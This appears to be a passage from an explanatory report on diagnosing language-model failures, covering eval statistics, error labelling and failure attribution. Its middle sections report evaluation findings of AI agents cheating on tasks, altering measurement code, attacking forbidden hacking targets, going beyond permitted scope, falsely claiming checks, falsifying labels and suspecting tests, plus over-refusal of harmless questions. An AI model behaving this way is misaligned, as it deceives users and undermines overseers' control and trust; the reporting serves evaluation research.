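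Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated rules or figures as current, and others described a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. These errors can affect what people believe they are entitled to, which scores on obscure trivia don't measure.

The causes of these errors are harder to establish. An outdated figure may come from the model's weights or from an old web page. A chatbot that omits a difference between England and Scotland may not have learned it, or may have learned it but failed to identify it as relevant. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, it can sometimes produce the fact, but the developer may have changed the system overnight or a search may have returned a different page. Repeating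 the question with search off and the model version fixed would help separate these explanations.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. Each entry is a case in which an error got past the person who submitted the filing and reached a judge. The database is good evidence of harm, but it can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with a model. Its total also leaves out errors that lawyers corrected or courts missed, and it can grow because more lawyers use models or because judges check more carefully.

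An OpenAI simulation measured misconduct over a known number of tasks. The company took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring model then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Levels 1 and 2, which often involve overstated confidence or exaggerated claims of success, occurred in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. Level 3, which covers actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without asking, occurred in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol.

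Mild misconduct was therefore common and serious misconduct rare, at least in these employees' tasks. The estimate depends on the monitor's judgement and on how realistic the simulated tools were. Astra's thinking also showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and this suspicion might have made Astra behave better than it would in real use. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model suspected a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

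### When an agent cheats or misreports its work

Long tasks give a model more opportunities to appear successful without doing what the user asked. Suppose an agent is asked to make a program faster and instead alters the code that measures its speed. Understanding the scoring and working out how to exploit it takes knowledge and reasoning, but this cheating doesn't show whether the agent could have sped up the program. Counting the run as a failure could therefore understate the agent's ability, but counting it as a success would credit it with work it didn't do.

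OpenAI tested one form of cheating with very difficult hacking exercises. Each exercise had an authorised target and an easier one that was off limits. According to the system card, Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of cases, so it usually failed without cheating. OpenAI's launch post gives 48.2% for Sol, and a later version of the test gives 59.6% for attempted attacks. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but all three figures show that Sol often cheated under these conditions.

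Some agents misreport what they did. In OpenAI's coding test, a model fails if its final message misleads the user, for example by claiming to have checked work it did not check. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol misled the user four times as often as Astra. In another test, where tasks needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without its usual instructions against it, so the ratios are better evidence of the difference between the models than of how often users encounter this behaviour.

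These failures resemble the lies that the MASK benchmark measures, but here no one asks the model to say something false. The model's own record of the task usually shows that the search failed or the check never took place. More knowledge of the world, better arithmetic or better planning would not correct the report.

A research agent may also do all its work honestly and still get a poor result. Suppose it writes and runs the code for a study, but experts in the field reject its conclusions. Engineering was not the obstacle, but we can't tell from the rejection alone whether the agent lacked knowledge of the field, drew bad inferences or misjudged what would count as convincing evidence.

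Whether people get to use a model can also depend on its honesty and respect for limits. OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before it made them broadly available to its own staff as coding agents. Higher scores on factual or reasoning benchmarks would not meet that requirement.

The system card also reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises in which the model appeared to have internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

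Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated task of labelling data for research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate labels would cause.

In both tests, adding a few sentences to the prompt removed almost all of the misconduct. That could suggest that Astra had lacked information about what the people in charge wanted. But in a subset of the institute's runs that were more likely to lead to an attack, Astra always considered the permitted scope in its thinking and often went beyond it anyway. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not determine how much this influenced Astra's actions.

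## How to diagnose a single task

A company that uses a model to answer chemistry questions needs to know what limits the model on those questions, and results from other tasks can't establish this. The company can find out by running small versions of the experiments described so far. These require questions with checked answers, a list of the facts each answer depends on, and a model whose version and settings stay fixed except where a test changes them.

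### Running the checks

The tester first sorts the replies into right, wrong, abstained and refused. When a model declines to answer, its stated reason is a poor guide to the cause. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this with *RefusalBench*. They planted defects in passages, such as a contradiction or a missing detail, and asked models either to answer from the passage or to decline and name the defect. On short-answer questions, GPT-4o rarely answered when it should have declined, but it named the right kind of defect only 54.1% of the time. It also declined over 60% of the questions it could have answered. Changes in the reply during the later checks are better evidence of the cause than the model's explanation.

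Next, the tester asks each question again, perhaps ten times, in separate conversations. If the right answer appears even occasionally, the model can probably reach it but does so unreliably. If the model gives the right answer one time in ten, ten attempts will miss it about 35% of the time, and 30 attempts about 4% of the time. The tester should remove any answer options, because a model guessing at random among four has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

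The tester should record both the average score and the share of questions solved at least once, because the two can move in opposite directions. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Kimi-K2.6 on 30 competition problems, with four attempts at each. With descriptions of its tools, the model was right in 104 of 120 attempts and solved all 30 problems at least once. Without them, it was right in 116 attempts but solved 29 problems at least once.

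The third check is to quiz the model on each needed fact separately, without answer options and in at least two wordings. For the potassium chlorate problem, the quiz would ask what the compound decomposes into and how much a mole of oxygen gas weighs. The tester then checks the facts against a reference work, adds them to the prompt, and repeats the original questions. Before the rerun, a second person should remove any line that gives away the solution. An equally long list of true but irrelevant facts makes a useful control, because a longer prompt can change the results by itself.

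The tester then does two more runs with higher reasoning effort, one without the facts and one with them. Finally, the tester rewords any refused questions that are harmless but sound dangerous, for instance by stating that a question comes from a school worksheet. If the subject itself is hazardous, the refusal may be intended, and the tester should count it without rewording the question.

| Check | Result | Cause it favours | Rival explanation |
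|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Right answer sometimes appears | Unreliable recall or a slip in reasoning | A lucky guess |
| Ask again | Right answer never appears | Missing fact or method | Too few attempts, or a wrong answer key |
| Quiz on each fact | Model fails the quiz | Fact not stored or not recalled | Unclear quiz question |
| Quiz on each fact | Model passes the quiz but fails the problem | Faulty inference | The quiz prompted a recall that the problem does not |
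| Supply the facts | Gain | Fact not stored or not recalled | The list suggested a method |
| Raise reasoning effort | Gain | Faulty inference | Thinking helped the model recall a fact |
| Do both | Still wrong | Missing method | Incomplete fact list, misreading or refusal |
| Reword a refused question | Right answer | Over-refusal | The new wording is easier |

### An invented example with 200 questions

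Suppose a tester puts 200 chemistry questions to one model in four conditions. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Right answers | Usual reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 52% (104) | 61% (122) |
| Question with verified facts | 70% (140) | 84% (168) |

Facts and reasoning together add 32 percentage points, but how much each contributes depends on which the tester adds first. The facts add 18 points if they come first and 23 if they come second, while reasoning adds 9 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second. The success formula predicts most of this difference because its factors multiply, which would put the combined score at 70 × 61/52, or about 82%.

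Facts have the larger effect in both orders here, but in other cases the order can reverse the diagnosis. *Concorde* (2025), a study of computer processors, describes a processor that slows down after designers shrink both its caches and its load queue. If they shrink the load queue first, that change seems to make almost no difference, so the caches appear to cause nearly all of the slowdown. Shrinking the caches first leads to the opposite conclusion.

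A common solution is to average each change's contribution over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953. In the chemistry example:

facts = (18 + 23)/2 = 20.5 points

reasoning = (9 + 14)/2 = 11.5 points

The two values sum to the 32-point gain. *Compositional RL* (2026) lists the four requirements that only the Shapley value meets. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable factors must get equal credit, a factor that never changes a result must get none, and each factor's shares must add when two problems are combined. With a third change, such as rewording refused questions, the tester would need to test eight conditions and average over six orders.

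The Shapley value divides credit for a joint gain, which is not always what a developer needs to know. A developer who can make only one change should compare the gains from each change alone, 18 and 9 points, which is also the comparison required by the definition of a bottleneck. A developer who has already added the facts should expect reasoning to add 14 points, rather than its Shapley value of 11.5.

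Some of the gain from the high reasoning setting may also come from better recall. Suppose the model got 28 questions wrong at the usual setting but right at the high one, and it also got 14 of those right at the usual setting when the tester supplied the facts. If the model had also failed the quiz on the facts relevant to one of those 14 questions at the usual setting, better recall is a likely explanation for the gain on that question.

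### How much 200 questions can show

Another 200 questions from the same course would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score p on n independent questions marked right or wrong:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 52% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 45% to 59%.

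If the tester had used a separate set of 200 questions for each setting, the standard error of the 9-point gain from more reasoning would be √(3.5² + 3.4²), or about 4.9 points. The interval for the gain would run from about −1 to 19 points, which includes zero, so the gain might look doubtful.

Using the same questions in both conditions makes the comparison more precise, because questions that are easy or hard in both no longer add noise. Suppose more reasoning turned 28 wrong answers into right ones and 10 right answers into wrong ones, for a net gain of 18 questions, or 9 points. The standard error is now about 3.0 points, and the interval runs from about 3 to 15. McNemar's test uses only the 38 questions whose result changed. If the extra reasoning made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 10 would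 occur only about 0.5% of the time.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, estimated that across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, the usual formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test. The paper also gives a formula for planning a test. In the chemistry example, about 180 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point gain. Detecting a 5-point gain would take about 590 questions if the same share of answers changed.

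To show that facts matter more than reasoning, a tester needs to compare those two conditions directly. Suppose the model answered 40 questions correctly only with the facts and 22 only with more reasoning. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence, though weaker than the evidence for either gain alone. The 5-point difference between the two orders is much less certain because it depends on all four scores. Its standard error would be 6.4 points with four separate samples, and pairing the results by question would have to cut that by more than half to distinguish 5 points from zero.

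Asking each question several times reduces the error further. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Averaging four answers per question then halves the variance of the score, which would lower the standard error in the chemistry test from 3.5 to about 2.5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examines HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. The smallest difference that typically counts as significant falls from 11 points with separate samples to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging.

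The repeated answers do not count as extra questions, so 200 questions asked four times are still 200 questions. Related questions cause a similar problem. If the 200 questions came from 40 worksheets with five questions each, a model that misunderstood one worksheet might fail all five. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

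### The 32 questions that remain

In the invented example, the model still gets 32 questions (16%) wrong with both the facts and more reasoning. The tester applies the checks in the table from top to bottom and puts each question in the first row that fits.

| Finding | Questions | Share of all 200 | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, but right after rewording | 9 | 4.5% | Over-refusal |
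| Wrong answer key or ambiguous question | 4 | 2.0% | Faulty test |
| Right in at least one of ten further attempts | 8 | 4.0% | Slip in reasoning |
| Never right, and the answer contradicts a supplied fact | 5 | 2.5% | Misreading |
| Never right, with no such contradiction | 6 | 3.0% | Missing method, or a fact missing from the list |

Refusals form the largest group, although looking only at facts and reasoning would have missed them. With so few questions, the ranking is uncertain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for small samples of right-or-wrong results. For 9 out of 32, that interval runs from 16% to 45%.

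The order of the rows also affects the counts. Suppose that in three of the eight questions with an occasional right answer, the failed attempts contradicted a supplied fact. If the tester had checked for contradictions first, misreading would account for eight questions instead of five, and slips for five instead of eight.

### Can people and models name the cause?

Reading the failed answers and labeling each with a cause would be quicker. LSR-Ben, the benchmark of flawed solutions introduced earlier, has five useful categories for this. A knowledge-based error brings in false outside knowledge, such as a wrong atomic mass. A factual error contradicts the problem itself, for instance by using 94 g when the question gives 49 g. A computational error is a miscalculation, and a logical error draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from the available information. The fifth category covers everything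 else.

Applying even clear categories takes considerable effort. Three annotators labelled each LSR-Ben solution, and those who disagreed read one another's reasons in up to two further rounds. All three then agreed on 76.4% of the solutions in the final set, and they would presumably have agreed less often without reading one another's reasons. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of the solutions, mostly or partly because no majority emerged.

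Raw agreement can mislead because two people will sometimes choose the same label by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between labellers, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), law students sorted errors in 480 answers about Vietnamese law into nine categories, and the two who independently labelled each answer reached a kappa of 0.72. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared labels from human experts, GPT-5.2 and Claude on 50 errors. Kappa was at least 0.57 between people and models, but the labels from all three sources matched only 68.2% of the time. The disagreements included cases where a model misapplied domain knowledge, which could count as a conceptual error or a reasoning error. A tester who wants to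 separate knowledge from reasoning will meet many such cases.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how badly labelling can go wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 inspected twelve models' solutions to mathematics problems in eleven languages. One category covered solutions in which the model noticed a necessary part of the problem but then dropped or misused it. Another covered solutions that began correctly but went wrong at a later step.

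Half the failures showed evidence of more than one category. The classifier kept only the first category that matched, so the share it labeled "noticed-and-dropped" ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% depending on the order of the tests. Swapping two tests changed the most common category for eleven of the twelve models.

Beesetty also asked native speakers to judge 179 of the solutions. They almost always agreed with the inspector on whether the answer was right, with a kappa of 0.932. They agreed in only 72 of 142 cases (50.7%) on whether a failed solution had identified something and then dropped it. Chance alone would give 45.7% agreement, so kappa was only about 0.09.

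People could apply the category with some consistency, since a second group of native speakers agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.659. When the same Claude model received the instructions written for people, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Its original instructions used a broader definition and a different format. Before trusting a model's labels, a tester should therefore have two people independently label the same sample, and should give the model the same instructions as the people.

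Some of the disagreement came from faulty questions. The Bengali and Chinese translations of two problems omitted that certain puppies had spots, which changed the answer from 89% to 11%. Of 32 solutions to these versions, the inspector put 27 in the noticed-and-dropped category, while the two groups of people put 4 and 8 there. Reading the questions on which people and the model disagreed exposed the error.

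Finding the faulty step is hard even if you don't have to classify the error. GPT-5.5, with thinking off, located the first error in about 40% of the flawed solutions in LSR-Ben. It missed 43.2% of computational errors but only 15.5% of knowledge-based ones, so a tally based on its findings would make arithmetic look more reliable than it was.

For agents, researchers call this task automated failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) found that models were better at identifying the responsible agent when they saw the whole record at once, but better at finding the exact step when they read it in stages.

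In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 on 311 agent runs, each with one planted error. The models found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of runs. A simple classifier that looked at the words of each step in isolation found it in every run, so the planted errors evidently had recognisable wording.

Models trained on these runs also scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned a different shortcut, which was to find where the agent's written reasoning stopped, since it almost always stopped at the planted error. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a model can find errors that arise naturally. On 55 natural failures from another benchmark, GPT-4.1 found the first faulty turn 54.5% of the time and a word-based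 classifier 20.0%. At that level of accuracy, a model's label is a reasonable guide to what to test next, but supplying the suspected fact or correcting the suspected step gives much stronger evidence.

### New models and the cost of a fix

A diagnosis applies to one model on one set of questions. If the next model has learned most of the chemistry facts, its baseline might rise to 72% and the supplied facts might add only 4 points. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) found a related effect when it measured how much different models improved the parts of an agent. The Shapley values changed with the agent's default model, although about 85% of the pairwise rankings between the tested models stayed the same. A tester who keeps the questions, fact lists and prompts can repeat the four conditions whenever the model changes, and should add harder questions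 as the old ones become too easy.

The biggest gain may also cost the most. Suppose the company handles 10,000 questions a month at one cent each, and high reasoning effort costs 5.8 times as much, the ratio Li and colleagues found for two OpenAI models. The extra reasoning would cost $480 a month for a gain of 9 points. A checked collection of chemistry facts would gain 18 points, but if it costs $30,000 to build, it would be far more expensive than the extra reasoning, at least in the first few years. Rewording the prompt so the model stops refusing worksheet questions might take an afternoon and recover up to 4.5 points.
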